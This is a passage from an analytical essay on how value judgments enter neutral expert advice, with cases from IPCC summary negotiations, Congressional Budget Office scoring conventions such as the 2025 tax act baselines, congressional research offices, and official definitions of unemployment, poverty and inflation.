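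The diagram remained, but governments never settled how closely it should relate to policy. A draft for the fifth assessment used dotted lines to draw more attention to warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, limits that governments were already discussing. The United Kingdom, with Slovenia's support, proposed removing the lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral". This would have made the connection with a political target harder to see without changing any of the scientists' judgments about impacts.

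### Country groupings in 2014

Figures prepared for the 2014 mitigation report sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. One showed a steep rise in emissions from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China and Brazil, and this rise drove the global increase between 2000 and 2010, according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. The authors told delegates in Berlin that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that the alternative groupings would hide how little the poorest countries emit.

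The IPCC's official account of the session (2014) lists 13 delegations, including Saudi Arabia, India, Egypt, Malaysia and the Maldives, that recorded reservations about the income groups. Several made the technical argument that countries move between income groups, so fixing each country in one group can distort a trend. Some developing countries also had a political worry that the figures would draw attention away from the emissions that rich countries had built up over a longer period, and would shift the burden of action onto countries that had only recently become less poor. Bolivia conceded that the grouping might suit scientific results but thought it "may not be equally appropriate from the policy-making perspective".

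The value judgment concerned which facts about a country bear on its responsibility. Countries can be grouped accurately by current income, which draws attention to recent growth and the ability to pay, or by the climate convention's older division between developed and developing countries, which draws attention to who industrialised first.

A contact group argued about the figures for three days. The authors offered to drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, but several countries still objected. Delegates then deleted the figures, the related paragraphs and even two references to the relevant chapters. The figures stayed in the long report, where far fewer policymakers would look for them.

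The deletions also removed a comparison between emissions counted where goods are made and where they are consumed. Some of the objecting countries might have welcomed that comparison, since it assigns the emissions from exported goods to the buyers. By abstaining, the IPCC avoided endorsing anyone's view of responsibility, but it left policymakers with less information. The effect was also not neutral, because it suited the countries that had wanted the income figures removed.

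### Scenarios that rely on bioenergy with carbon capture

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) means growing plants that absorb carbon dioxide, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. In the 2014 report's scenarios most likely to keep warming below 2°C, greenhouse gases typically exceeded the target level for a time. BECCS or new forests then brought the level back down after 2050, although nobody had used BECCS on anything like that scale.

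Such scenarios rest on two value judgments. Using models that minimize cost gives cost priority over considerations such as who controls the land. Relying on later removal also leaves future generations with the risk that the technology will fail. Bolivia objected on technical and moral grounds, stating in its reservation that the IPCC's science ranked "economic rationality" above other social and human values, and that such technologies threatened the rights of indigenous peoples and of Mother Earth.

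Delegates settled the matter by agreeing on wording. They kept the scenarios but stated that many depended on widespread use of BECCS and forests, and that these methods were of uncertain availability and carried risks "to varying degrees". This fairly disclosed the technical assumption but did not address Bolivia's complaint about the values behind it.

Critics outside the meeting, including the researchers Kevin Anderson and Oliver Geden, thought modellers were telling politicians what they wanted to hear, namely that their targets were still achievable. Pearce and Mahony add that the IPCC avoided the question of whether societies would accept using so much land for energy crops. One of the report's lead authors had told delegates that the scenarios were meant to help people evaluate options, not to show whether those options were feasible. But readers may well assume that an option is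 available if an authoritative report includes it in scenario after scenario.

### Map-makers and corridor-makers

On the first morning of the Berlin meeting, Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the mitigation group, compared scientists to map-makers and policymakers to navigators. He and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch developed the comparison into a model for assessments. They argue that experts should explore several routes to a goal and describe the side effects of each, drawing on a wide range of moral and political viewpoints. Policymakers then choose, and what they learn about the routes may lead them to reconsider the goal. For example, a government committed to limiting warming to 2°C might learn that the cheapest route needs farmland for energy crops. It could accept higher food prices, pay more for another route, or decide that the target is not worth its side effects.

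This is more realistic than asking scientists for facts and politicians for values in one pass, because people often don't know how much they value a goal until they see what it requires. It also lets the IPCC discuss values without choosing between them. The social scientists Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen reply that the IPCC has become a "corridor-maker" as well as a map-maker. Its scenarios come largely from economic models, so a route that looks too expensive in those models may never appear on the map.

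The Berlin record supports this reply. The authors had about 900 mitigation scenarios in their database, but only two studies had explored greenhouse gas levels below the main range, as a 1.5°C limit would require, and their results could not be fitted into the database. The summary mentioned these scenarios, but policymakers who preferred the lower limit had far fewer scenarios to draw on.

Governments later asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, published in 2018. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in *Part V* (2022), edited by De Pryck and Hulme, argue that its pathways were radical about technology but conservative about society. Many included large investments in nuclear power or in removing carbon dioxide from the air, which readers could take as advocacy, but none proposed fundamental changes to the economic and social order. Social scientists had argued for such changes for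 decades, but few studies of any kind had explored ways to reach 1.5°C. An advisory body that maps policy options can reduce this problem by commissioning studies of neglected ones, but a body that only assesses published work has to wait for others to do those studies.

### Two complaints about the neutrality claim

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown call the IPCC's claim to neutrality "extremely misleading" and argue that misunderstandings of it have damaged the panel's work and image. In their view, the IPCC tells governments that action is needed and describes a range of options, but leaves the choice to them. That policy is reasonable, but someone who takes "neutral" to mean free of values will feel deceived on discovering how much judgment the reports contain. Havstad and Brown think the IPCC should keep neutrality as an aim only in a sense that fits what it does.

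Pielke would rather change what the IPCC does. In late 2024 he criticised its chair, Jim Skea, for a speech at the UN climate summit in Baku that stressed urgency and the benefits of acting soon. Skea singled out wind and solar power and mentioned how quickly the Global Methane Pledge could reduce warming if countries joined it. Pielke compares this to a statistics agency promoting the president's policies with every unemployment report. He thinks that in the sixth assessment the physical science group largely kept to its mandate, the impacts group often slipped into advocacy, and a narrow set of experts captured the mitigation group.

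Skea's remark about methane was a factual claim and may well be true. Pielke's better point is that Skea chose which technologies and pledges to mention. Skea could reply that he was only telling governments how to reach a goal they had already adopted. That would answer the charge that he chose the goal for them, but not the complaint that he left out other ways of reaching it.

### What the records miss

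Negotiation records are good evidence of which passages governments think contain value judgments, because delegates have strong reasons to examine every line. They are weaker evidence of motives, because a delegation that fears the political use of a graph can object to its method instead, and that objection may still be correct. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also often leaves countries unnamed when it describes contact groups, where much of the hard bargaining takes place.

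The records are least useful for identifying values that no delegation contests. According to Lidskog and Sundqvist, all the illustrative pathways in the 2018 report assumed that economies could keep growing while emissions fell. Most governments want growth, so their delegates have little reason to question that assumption. Bolivia came closest to questioning it when it complained about economic rationality in Berlin.

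Authors may also settle a value judgment among themselves. Before the 2007 report, new models suggested that the sea could rise much faster than earlier assessments estimated. Pearce and Mahony describe how IPCC authors could not agree on these results and left them out of the headline range. The decision involved inductive risk, because a coastal planner might have wanted to know about a small chance of disaster. Since it arose from disagreement among scientists, a list of government objections probably would not include it.

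### What IPCC authors think

*Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* (Gundersen 2020) fills part of this gap with interviews of climate scientists who had written for the IPCC. The scientists endorsed the value-free ideal as a goal, both in advising policymakers and in speaking publicly. But they also believed that scientists have moral responsibilities and should produce work useful for policy. Gundersen concludes that these beliefs challenge the ideal.

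*Science for transformative change* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 experts in 2020, out of roughly 60 whom the researchers contacted. All of them thought the IPCC had managed to be relevant without being prescriptive, but they disagreed about whether its work was purely scientific or a mixture of science and politics. They described three ways of staying on the right side of the line:

- They discuss options and consequences, and avoid saying who is responsible for emissions.
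- They start from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the Paris Agreement.
- They present the problem in terms that fit existing political views of it.

Each method avoids an open recommendation, but none is free of values. Silence about responsibility benefits large emitters, as the dispute over income groups showed. Starting from adopted goals is safer, but it offers little to someone who thinks the goals are wrong. Fitting the problem to existing views makes it harder to raise options that those views exclude.

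Some of the experts were less comfortable. One thought that when the heads of the IPCC presented reports, their presentations sometimes sounded "a lot like advocacy", a complaint close to Pielke's. Another described lowering the stated confidence in a finding when a colleague was unhappy with it. This helps a group agree, but policymakers may take the confidence level as a measure of the evidence alone.

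The sample limits what these answers can show. About two-thirds of those contacted did not take part, and those who did may think better of the IPCC than those who didn't. Only three of the 18 participants (17%) came from the Global South, compared with 35% of the sixth assessment's authors. This gap matters because developing countries raised most of the objections in 1995 and 2014.

### The seventh assessment cycle

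Governments have argued about when to publish the three reports of the current cycle, the seventh assessment. One group of countries wants all three in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at a summit in late 2028. The Paris Agreement requires these stocktakes as regular reviews of climate action. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of a later schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timeline. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

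Both sides can appeal to the IPCC's rule. A report that arrives after the stocktake is less policy-relevant, but opponents of the faster schedule object to "politicising" the science by fitting it to a political deadline. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that authors joined only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. All four timetables that delegates considered in Addis Ababa would release the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would finish the other reports by October that year, and two would delay at least the mitigation report until 2029. Governments therefore disagree about when to release the reports that bear most directly on policy.

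The meeting resumed online in December, and on the 4th governments agreed a budget for 2027, which lets work continue. They postponed the decision on the timeline until a session in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Skea had warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later schedule may get one without the IPCC agreeing to it.

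## Budget and legislative research offices: one bill, several scores

Budget estimates allow a more direct check than negotiation records, which depend on what delegates noticed and chose to dispute. An analyst can change one convention, repeat the calculation and see how much the estimate changes. When CBO did this for a tax law in 2025, its two estimates differed by almost $3.8 trillion.

Congress set up CBO in the 1970s as an alternative to the White House's own budget office. The agency has about 275 staff, and its director, Phillip Swagel, worked in the Treasury under George W. Bush, according to the Associated Press (2025). In *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), CBO says it makes no policy recommendations and hires people without regard to party. It also limits its employees' political activities and consults outside experts with a range of views.

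### How CBO builds a cost estimate

A cost estimate, or "score", starts from the baseline, which is CBO's projection of federal spending and revenue over ten years if existing laws generally stay in place. Analysts then project the same ten years with the bill in force. The score is the difference:

cost of a bill = deficits with the bill − deficits in the baseline

The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional office, supply the figures for taxes. Both offices allow for changes in behaviour, so an estimate for a higher cigarette tax assumes that some people will smoke less. They normally leave out effects on the size of the economy.

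Some conventions deal with uncertainty about what officials will do. If the administration has formally proposed a regulation but not yet adopted it, CBO typically includes half of the expected effect in its baseline, according to its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), a set of replies to members of Congress. A regulation that would cost $10 billion therefore counts as $5 billion, although it will probably cost either $10 billion or nothing.

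A score covers only the federal budget. When CBO analyses a medical treatment, it counts the government's share of the cost, the savings from better health, and the changes in spending and revenue that follow when people live longer. A drug that keeps retired people alive can look more expensive because they go on drawing pensions, while the value of their extra years of life is not counted.

A score also doesn't show who gains and who loses. CBO published that information about the 2025 tax act separately, after four Democrats asked for it. In *CBO Analyzes Distributional Effects of Budget Act*, Shaw reports that the lowest-income households would lose an average of $1,200 a year, while those in the middle and at the top would gain.

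The ten-year window leaves out later effects. Suppose a cure costs the government $5 billion now and saves it $8 billion from year 12 onwards. A standard estimate would show only the $5 billion, though CBO can calculate longer-term effects if Congress asks and there is enough data. Legislators also have an incentive to make tax cuts temporary, because the years after a cut expires add nothing to its score. Most estimates also follow the convention of leaving out interest on any extra debt.

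These omissions are reasonable in a budget document. But a legislator who treats the score as a measure of whether a bill is worth passing has accepted that only federal money over the next decade matters.

### The 2025 tax act under two baselines

A 1985 statute requires CBO's baseline to depart from current law in several ways. CBO must assume that most expiring spending programmes above a certain size will continue, and that Social Security will pay full pensions after its main trust fund runs out, which CBO projected for 2033. With some smaller adjustments, these rules added $3.1 trillion to the deficits CBO projected in January 2025 for the following decade. CBO generally assumes that expiring tax cuts will end on schedule. Measured against this baseline, a bill that renews food stamps unchanged therefore costs nothing, while a bill that renews an expiring income tax cut adds to the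 deficit.

This difference became important in 2025 because many of the Republicans' 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. The Senate's budget resolution let its Budget Committee chair assume that they would continue. Against this "current policy" baseline, which extended 26 provisions of the 2017 act, CBO (2025) estimated that the Senate's June draft would reduce deficits by $508 billion. Against current law, the same draft would have increased them by nearly $3.3 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reported.

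After the bill became law in July, CBO (2025) put the increase in deficits at $3.4 trillion, measured against current law. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reported a reduction of $366 billion when measured against current policy. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, described two further CBO estimates that include interest.

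| What CBO scored | Convention | Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Current law | Up nearly $3.3 trillion |
| Senate draft | Current policy | Down $508 billion |
| Enacted law | Current law | Up $3.4 trillion |
| Enacted law | Current policy | Down $366 billion |
| Enacted law | Current law, with interest | Up $4.1 trillion |
| Enacted law with its temporary provisions made permanent | Current law, with interest | Up $5 trillion |

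The two main scores of the enacted law differ by about $3.76 trillion, roughly the cost of continuing the 2017 tax cuts. CBO's current-law score counts that sum as a cost of the bill, while the current-policy score leaves it out because the baseline already includes it. The amounts people would pay in tax and the government would borrow are the same under both scores.

The choice of baseline still had legal consequences. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but restricts provisions that raise deficits beyond the period the budget covers. The resolution also let the Finance Committee's part of the bill add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO whether that part would break either limit. In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, Swagel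 (2025) replied that it would break both under CBO's usual baseline, because it would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits and keep raising them after 2034. He added in footnotes that under the Senate's baseline it would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not raise them after 2034.

Each baseline implies a value judgment about which choices need defending. Under a current-law baseline, a tax cut that Congress made temporary is assumed to expire, so anyone who wants to extend it has to justify the cost. Under a current-policy baseline, people's present tax bills are considered normal, and letting them rise needs justifying. Many taxpayers would see it that way. The current-policy baseline may also be the better forecast, since Congress typically extends expiring programmes and tax breaks, as the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, points out.

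The current-law baseline can be a poor forecast. CBO (2025) estimated that the 2025 act would trigger $415 billion in automatic spending cuts in 2026 under a separate pay-as-you-go law unless Congress acted. A fact sheet from the House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) listed "half a trillion dollars in Medicare cuts" among the act's effects. Congress then reset the law's running totals to zero (White House, 2026), and the cuts never happened.

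The best objection to what the Senate did is that switching baselines kept the post-2025 cost of the expiring tax cuts out of both bills' official scores. In 2017 Congress kept the official cost down by letting many of the cuts expire after 2025, so the current-law score left out their cost in later years. In 2025 the current-policy score left it out too, because the baseline already included those cuts. House Democrats also objected that the new baseline treated expiring policies inconsistently, counting the old temporary tax cuts as permanent but the act's own temporary tax breaks as ending on schedule.

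Republicans could reply that the usual baseline is inconsistent too, since it extends food stamps but not tax cuts. That would be a good argument for a general reform to treat all expiring policies alike, but a weaker one for changing the treatment of 26 provisions while the Senate was considering the bill that extended them.

### Student loans: a saving that becomes a cost

When the government lends money, it pays out now and gets repaid over decades. Analysts use a discount rate to convert the expected repayments into their value today. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, they use the interest rate on Treasury securities, which is roughly what the government pays to borrow. The alternative, fair value, uses a higher rate, or an equivalent adjustment, to reflect the return private investors would demand for taking the same risk.

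Suppose the government lends $100 and expects $150 back in ten years, after allowing for defaults. At a Treasury rate of 4%, that repayment is worth $101 today, so the loan makes a small profit. At a rate of 6%, the same repayment is worth $84, so the loan costs taxpayers $16.

CBO's *Fair-Value Estimates of the Cost of Selected Federal Credit Programs* found the same reversal on a much larger scale. In 2014 the agency projected that student loans issued from 2015 to 2024 would save the government about $135 billion under the Credit Reform Act method, but would cost about $88 billion at fair value. People could therefore cite the same report to argue either that the government was profiting from students or that it was subsidising them.

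The disagreement is about whether to count the risk taxpayers bear as a cost. Borrowers default more often in recessions, when tax revenue is falling and many taxpayers are already short of money. Supporters of fair value think a loss at such a time is worse than an equal loss in a boom, and that the estimate should reflect the difference. Opponents reply that the government can borrow cheaply and spread losses over many people and years, so it need not charge itself what a bank would charge. Part of this dispute is empirical and concerns markets, but someone also has to decide how much a dollar lost in hard times matters and whether a public lender should reason like a private one.

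CBO considers fair-value estimates "more comprehensive" and more helpful to lawmakers, according to its *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*. But Congress requires the budget to use the method in the Credit Reform Act, and the fair-value figures for most programmes are for information only, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* explains. CBO follows the law and publishes both estimates. For all federal credit issued in 2027, it expects a saving of $15.3 billion under the Act's method and a cost of $51.9 billion at fair value.

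CBO's official figures also mix the two methods. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that CBO used fair value for the mortgage guarantees of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control. On that basis the guarantees would cost $28 billion over 11 years, but under the rules for other loans they would have appeared to earn about $46 billion. A legislator comparing help for homebuyers with help for students would have been comparing figures calculated by different methods.

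The 2014 projection for student loans also proved wrong under the accounting method that produced it. CBO had projected a $135 billion gain on loans issued over the decade, but by 2024 it expected those loans to lose $205 billion under the same method, according to *Student Loans Cost $340 Billion More than Expected* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits. That $340 billion revision was larger than the $223 billion gap between the two accounting methods. Later governments had paused repayments during the pandemic and made repayment plans more generous, which an estimate based on current law was not meant to predict. More borrowers also chose the generous plans than forecasters had expected. In its latest estimates, CBO expects student loans issued in 2027 to cost $3.6 billion under one method and $13.7 billion under the other.

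### Dynamic scoring

A conventional estimate accounts for changes in individual behaviour but holds the size of the economy fixed. Dynamic scoring lets the size of the economy change too. If a tax cut leads people to work and invest more, the economy grows and the government recovers some of the lost revenue. If the same tax cut adds to government debt, interest rates may rise and private investment may fall.

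Supporters argue that leaving these effects out means assuming they are zero, which is surely wrong for a very large bill. Leaving them out may also disadvantage policies that promote growth. Critics reply that the estimates depend on disputed assumptions, such as how strongly people respond to tax rates and how a future Congress will deal with the debt. An office that has to choose those assumptions under political pressure may find it harder to protect its reputation. Dynamic estimates also take longer, and CBO says it does not produce them for most bills. A House rule requires them for major legislation where practicable, so a smaller bill that helps the economy may get no credit for it.

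*Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle, 2023) notes that Congress generally relies on CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation to decide whether a bill complies with its budget rules. A change in scoring method can therefore affect which bills comply.

The House version of the 2025 tax bill shows that dynamic scoring need not favour tax cuts. CBO's analysis, reproduced by Claremont McKenna College, started from a conventional estimate that the bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits, not counting interest. Faster growth would recover $85 billion of this, but higher interest rates would add $441 billion to the cost of existing debt, so including the full economic effects raised the bill's estimated cost. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, by contrast, expected growth under the Senate version to reduce deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion.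 The differences between the two versions are far too small to explain the gap between these estimates.

Dynamic scoring involves its own value judgment. If lower benefits push people to work longer hours, the estimate counts the extra tax they pay but not the free time they lose. Dynamic scoring captures more of a policy's effects on the budget without measuring whether people are better off.

### Attacks on CBO and its record

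Politicians who attack an advisor's methods may still want to use its authority to support their claims. In November 2025, Republicans on the House Budget Committee questioned Swagel about CBO's models, transparency and accuracy, and raised the idea of an independent audit. Yet the committee's own summary of the hearing, *Top Moments* (2025), opened with Swagel confirming that the 2025 act would lower health insurance premiums. CBO had estimated that benchmark premiums in the government-run insurance marketplaces would be 0.6% lower in 2034. In the same document, CBO estimated that 10 million more people would have no health insurance.

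One of the more specific complaints was about money Congress gave the tax authorities in 2022 to catch people who underpay. CBO had predicted that the money would bring in an extra $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde pointed out that the government had announced only $1.3 billion, and called the discrepancy a serious error. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came from a few specific initiatives and that nobody had tracked the total. That is a fair objection to Clyde's comparison, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right. CBO had already lowered its projections in February 2024, partly because the tax authorities were slow to hire and train auditors.

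Another representative, Lloyd Smucker, asked why CBO does not attach confidence levels to its estimates, as intelligence agencies do. CBO answered that it gives ranges for some economic and deficit projections, but that doing so for individual bills would cause delays and that it often lacks the data. Delay is a real problem for a committee about to vote, but a single figure implies more precision than CBO can offer, and legislators tend to repeat it without the paragraph about uncertainty.

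CBO regularly reports on its own accuracy, and its yearly transparency report, most recently CBO (2026), covers how it compares with other forecasters. In its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025, CBO underestimated revenue by 6% and spending by 2%, and overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. One year's errors are weak evidence about bias, which would show up as errors that repeatedly helped one side. A forecast of total revenue is also much easier to check than the score of a bill, because once a bill passes, nobody observes what would have happened without it.

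Outsiders could check more of the work if they had CBO's models. The agency publishes the code for some of them, but others rely on tax records and private health data that the law forbids it to release. CBO also says that preparing code for the public takes staff away from answering requests from Congress.

### AI and competing scores

On 27 November 2026 the Washington Post ran an opinion piece on AI and budget scoring. According to the summary on RealClearPolitics' *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026), its argument is that CBO will face more competition than ever, and that this will be good for both Congress and the agency.

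CBO already has some competition. After CBO released the code for one of its tax models, the Yale Budget Lab used that code to build an open-source model that simulates the effects of tax changes. AI systems that write code should make such projects cheaper. CBO also receives more requests than it can handle, gives priority to committees over individual members, and doesn't have to publish an estimate until a committee has approved a bill. A member who isn't on good terms with the committee's leaders may therefore have to vote in committee without an estimate.

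In January 2026 CBO told Congress that it had not yet considered building an AI platform to give legislators rough estimates. Its staff were using AI to write code and summarise draft bills. The main obstacles it listed were skills, money and the risk of leaking confidential data. An outside competitor would not have that data.

Competition could expose errors and make it routine to score a bill under several conventions. But it would not have settled the argument over the 2025 tax act, because CBO had already calculated both estimates and the Senate still had to decide which one counted. If scores were so easy to produce that dozens were available, each party could more easily find one it liked and present it as the independent estimate. An AI competitor would be most useful if it published its baseline and ran every bill through the same set of alternatives, regardless of who requested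 the score.

### Research offices: withdrawal and closure

The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, also advises Congress, but mostly in words rather than numbers. It is more than twice CBO's size, and it answers legislators' questions and writes policy reports. Its rules require it to work without partisan bias and bar it from advocating policies. For example, it may describe the arguments for a higher top income tax rate but may not recommend one.

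In September 2012 Thomas Hungerford, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, published a report on top tax rates since 1945. He found that cuts in those rates had little association with economic growth but appeared to go with a greater concentration of income at the top. Senate Republicans objected to the report's methods and language, including the phrase "tax cuts for the rich". The service withdrew the report later that month against the advice of its senior economists, as the New York Times revealed in November. It reissued the report in December, revised but with the main conclusions intact.

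Some of these objections were reasonable. "Tax cuts for the rich" is a slogan as well as a description, and "reductions in the top tax rates" would have conveyed the same finding. It was also fair to question whether a simple comparison over time can separate the effect of tax rates from everything else that affects growth. But the service could have addressed both objections in a revised edition while leaving the original available. Withdrawing the report kept a finding unwelcome to one party out of circulation during the last weeks of a presidential campaign in which tax rates were a major issue. A rule against advocacy gives critics legitimate grounds to complain about wording, and a nervous institution can respond by removing the evidence too.

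Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies, and put it under a board split equally between the two parties. Its reports usually set out several policy options without choosing one, which made it close to Pielke's honest broker. Its sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s nevertheless convinced some conservatives that it was biased. The office closed in 1995 after the new Republican majority cut off its funding.

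Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then House speaker, for the closure and wants Congress to rebuild the office. Republicans had also promised to cut Congress's own budget, so the closure is not clear evidence that they were punishing the office for its findings. But it shows that a balanced board and a list of options could not protect an advisor whose funders no longer thought they needed it. Members of both parties have tried to bring the office back, most recently with a bill that Will (2026) describes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*.

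### When a convention is fair

CBO describes its baseline as a "neutral benchmark" that gives the budget process consistency and stability. The baseline contains a value judgment, since it favours expiring spending over expiring tax cuts. But such a rule can still be fair to the people it governs, much as a fixed definition of unemployment can be fair to successive governments.

A convention is easiest to defend as fair when people adopt it before they know whom it will help, and then apply it to everyone. The ten-year window hurts some bills, but a party that loses from it this year may gain from it next year, and both parties can plan around it. Legislators can also compare this year's score with those of earlier bills. If each party could choose its own window, scores would mostly depend on which party was in charge.

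On this view, the Senate's baseline in 2025 was unfair mainly because of its timing and narrow scope. Current policy is a defensible starting point, and Congress could adopt it for all future bills, including those that extend temporary spending. The Credit Reform Act method does better on this test because Congress fixed it in law in 1990, and CBO still applies it to student loans even though the agency prefers the alternative.

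A well-known rule that is fair to both parties can still disadvantage people who have little influence over it, such as patients whose treatment saves money after year ten. It can also keep misleading legislators. CBO's practice of publishing a second figure is a good remedy because it preserves the common standard while showing how much the score depends on it.

Recalculating a score under a different convention can supply that second figure without any guessing about the analysts' motives. But it doesn't show which convention is right, and it tests only the conventions that someone thinks to vary. For example, both scores of the 2025 act stop at 2034, and both methods for student loans leave out what an education is worth to the student.

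## Official statistics: definitions and political pressure

Like a CBO baseline, a statistical definition fixes what counts before anyone calculates anything. Governments have also falsified statistics agencies' figures, prosecuted their staff and dismissed their heads. This cruder problem is easy to confuse with the problem of choosing definitions, but the two need different remedies.

### Who counts as unemployed

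The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. The official unemployment rate is their share of the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. *Trends in unemployment and other labor market difficulties* (Brundage, 2014) describes five other measures that the agency also publishes. The broadest adds people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but not recently, as well as part-timers who want full-time work.

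In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs, including 30 who work part-time but want full-time work. Another 30 have no job and are looking for one. A further 20 want work and looked for it earlier in the year but have stopped. The other 350 do not want a job, for example because they are retired, studying or caring for children.

official rate = 30 / (600 + 30) = 4.8%

broad rate = (30 + 20 + 30) / (600 + 30 + 20) = 12.3%

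A mayor seeking re-election could quote the first figure and her opponent the second, and neither would be lying. If a law gave extra help to towns with unemployment above 6%, the choice of definition alone would determine whether this town received it.

The two rates can also move differently. If ten of the 30 searchers stop looking but still want work, the official rate falls to 20/620, or 3.2%, even though nobody has found a job. The broad rate stays at 12.3%.

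Something similar may have happened in November 2026. According to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought most people who wanted a job already had one, but other analysts were alarmed. The unemployment rate can't show who was right, because people who retire happily and people who give up looking for work in despair both leave the labour force. Some of the broader data were more encouraging, with the number of part-timers who wanted full-time work falling by 8% from October, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026).

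Choosing a headline unemployment rate involves a value judgment about whose lack of work should worry a government most. A reasonable argument for the narrow rate, which counts only people without work who are looking for it, is that looking for a job is easier to measure than wanting one. The broad rate also counts a waiter who works 30 hours a week and wants 40 the same as someone with no work. But the narrow rate can fall when people lose hope and stop looking, because it no longer counts them.

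Governments can also change the unemployment rate by hiring people. The economist Charles Killingsworth calculated that the US rate in June 1976 would have been 8.1% rather than 7.5% if people in certain public job and student work programmes had been counted as unemployed. It was fair to count them as employed, since they had work, but the higher figure would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know how many people had not found work in the ordinary job market.

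BLS began publishing a range of measures that year. Its commissioner, Julius Shiskin, explained that "no single way of measuring unemployment can satisfy all analytical or ideological interests". The range is useful because the gap between measures changes. In the recovery after the 2001 recession, the broad rate averaged 1.7 times the official one, but by September 2014 it was double, at 11.8% against 5.9%. Involuntary part-time work had fallen much more slowly than unemployment, and the official rate alone would not have shown this.

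### Poverty and prices

The US government set its official poverty line in the 1960s at about three times the cost of a minimal food budget, and has since adjusted it only for inflation. The European Union's usual measure instead counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. If everyone's real income doubled overnight, poverty would fall sharply on the American measure and stay the same on the European one. The American measure treats poverty as a lack of necessities, while the European one treats it as falling too far behind other people.

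Poverty rates also depend on what counts as income. In 2021 Congress temporarily expanded a tax credit for families with children. On the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which includes tax credits, child poverty fell from 9.7% to 5.2% that year. On the official measure, it was 15.3%. The official measure excludes tax credits and food stamps, so the credit could not have directly lowered that rate, however large it was.

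The consumer price index raises a similar problem. It tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, and the US government uses it to increase pensions each year. In 1996, a commission appointed by the Senate Finance Committee and led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. The commission thought the index didn't account enough for people switching to cheaper goods and shops, or for new and better products.

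That bias compounds each year. A pension of $1,000 a month that rises with measured inflation of 3% reaches $1,806 after 20 years. If the government subtracts 1.1 points each year, the pension reaches only $1,457, or 19% less. Correcting the index would therefore have reduced future benefits without any legislator having to vote for a cut.

Part of the dispute was about facts, such as how often shoppers switch from beef to chicken when beef gets more expensive. But someone also had to decide what a pension is supposed to protect. If televisions improve, a statistician may record a fall in price because the buyer gets more for the same money. But a pensioner who was content with the old model and can no longer buy it has saved nothing. Retired people also spend a larger share of their income on medical care than the average household does, so an index that is accurate for the whole population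 could still misstate their cost of living.

Congress did not subtract the 1.1 points. BLS changed some of its methods, and it now also publishes an index that accounts more fully for consumers switching between goods and usually rises more slowly. Congress decides which index to use for each purpose. Since 2018 the government has used the slower index to adjust income tax brackets, which gradually raises taxes, while pensions still follow an older BLS index.

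### How agencies protect their figures

The international standard is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), which the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. It requires agencies to choose their methods according to "strictly professional considerations", publish information about those methods, and make statistics available impartially. It also entitles them to comment when people misuse statistics. A statistician who takes no position on whether unemployment benefits should rise may therefore still correct a minister who misquotes the unemployment rate.

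The principles cover who chooses a definition of unemployment or poverty and on what grounds, but not which definition is best. They have no means of enforcement, so national rules and habits matter more in practice.

One common rule is to announce release dates well in advance. BLS has scheduled its jobs reports through December 2027, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). A government that wanted to hold back a bad report until after an election would have to miss a publicly announced date. Publishing methods also helps, because outsiders can ask why a formula has changed.

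Other rules limit politicians' influence over the work. The European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped showing ministers its figures before publication, so they could no longer use early access to prepare a favourable story or ask for changes. In the United States, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics needs Senate confirmation and serves a four-year term.

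### Argentina's price index

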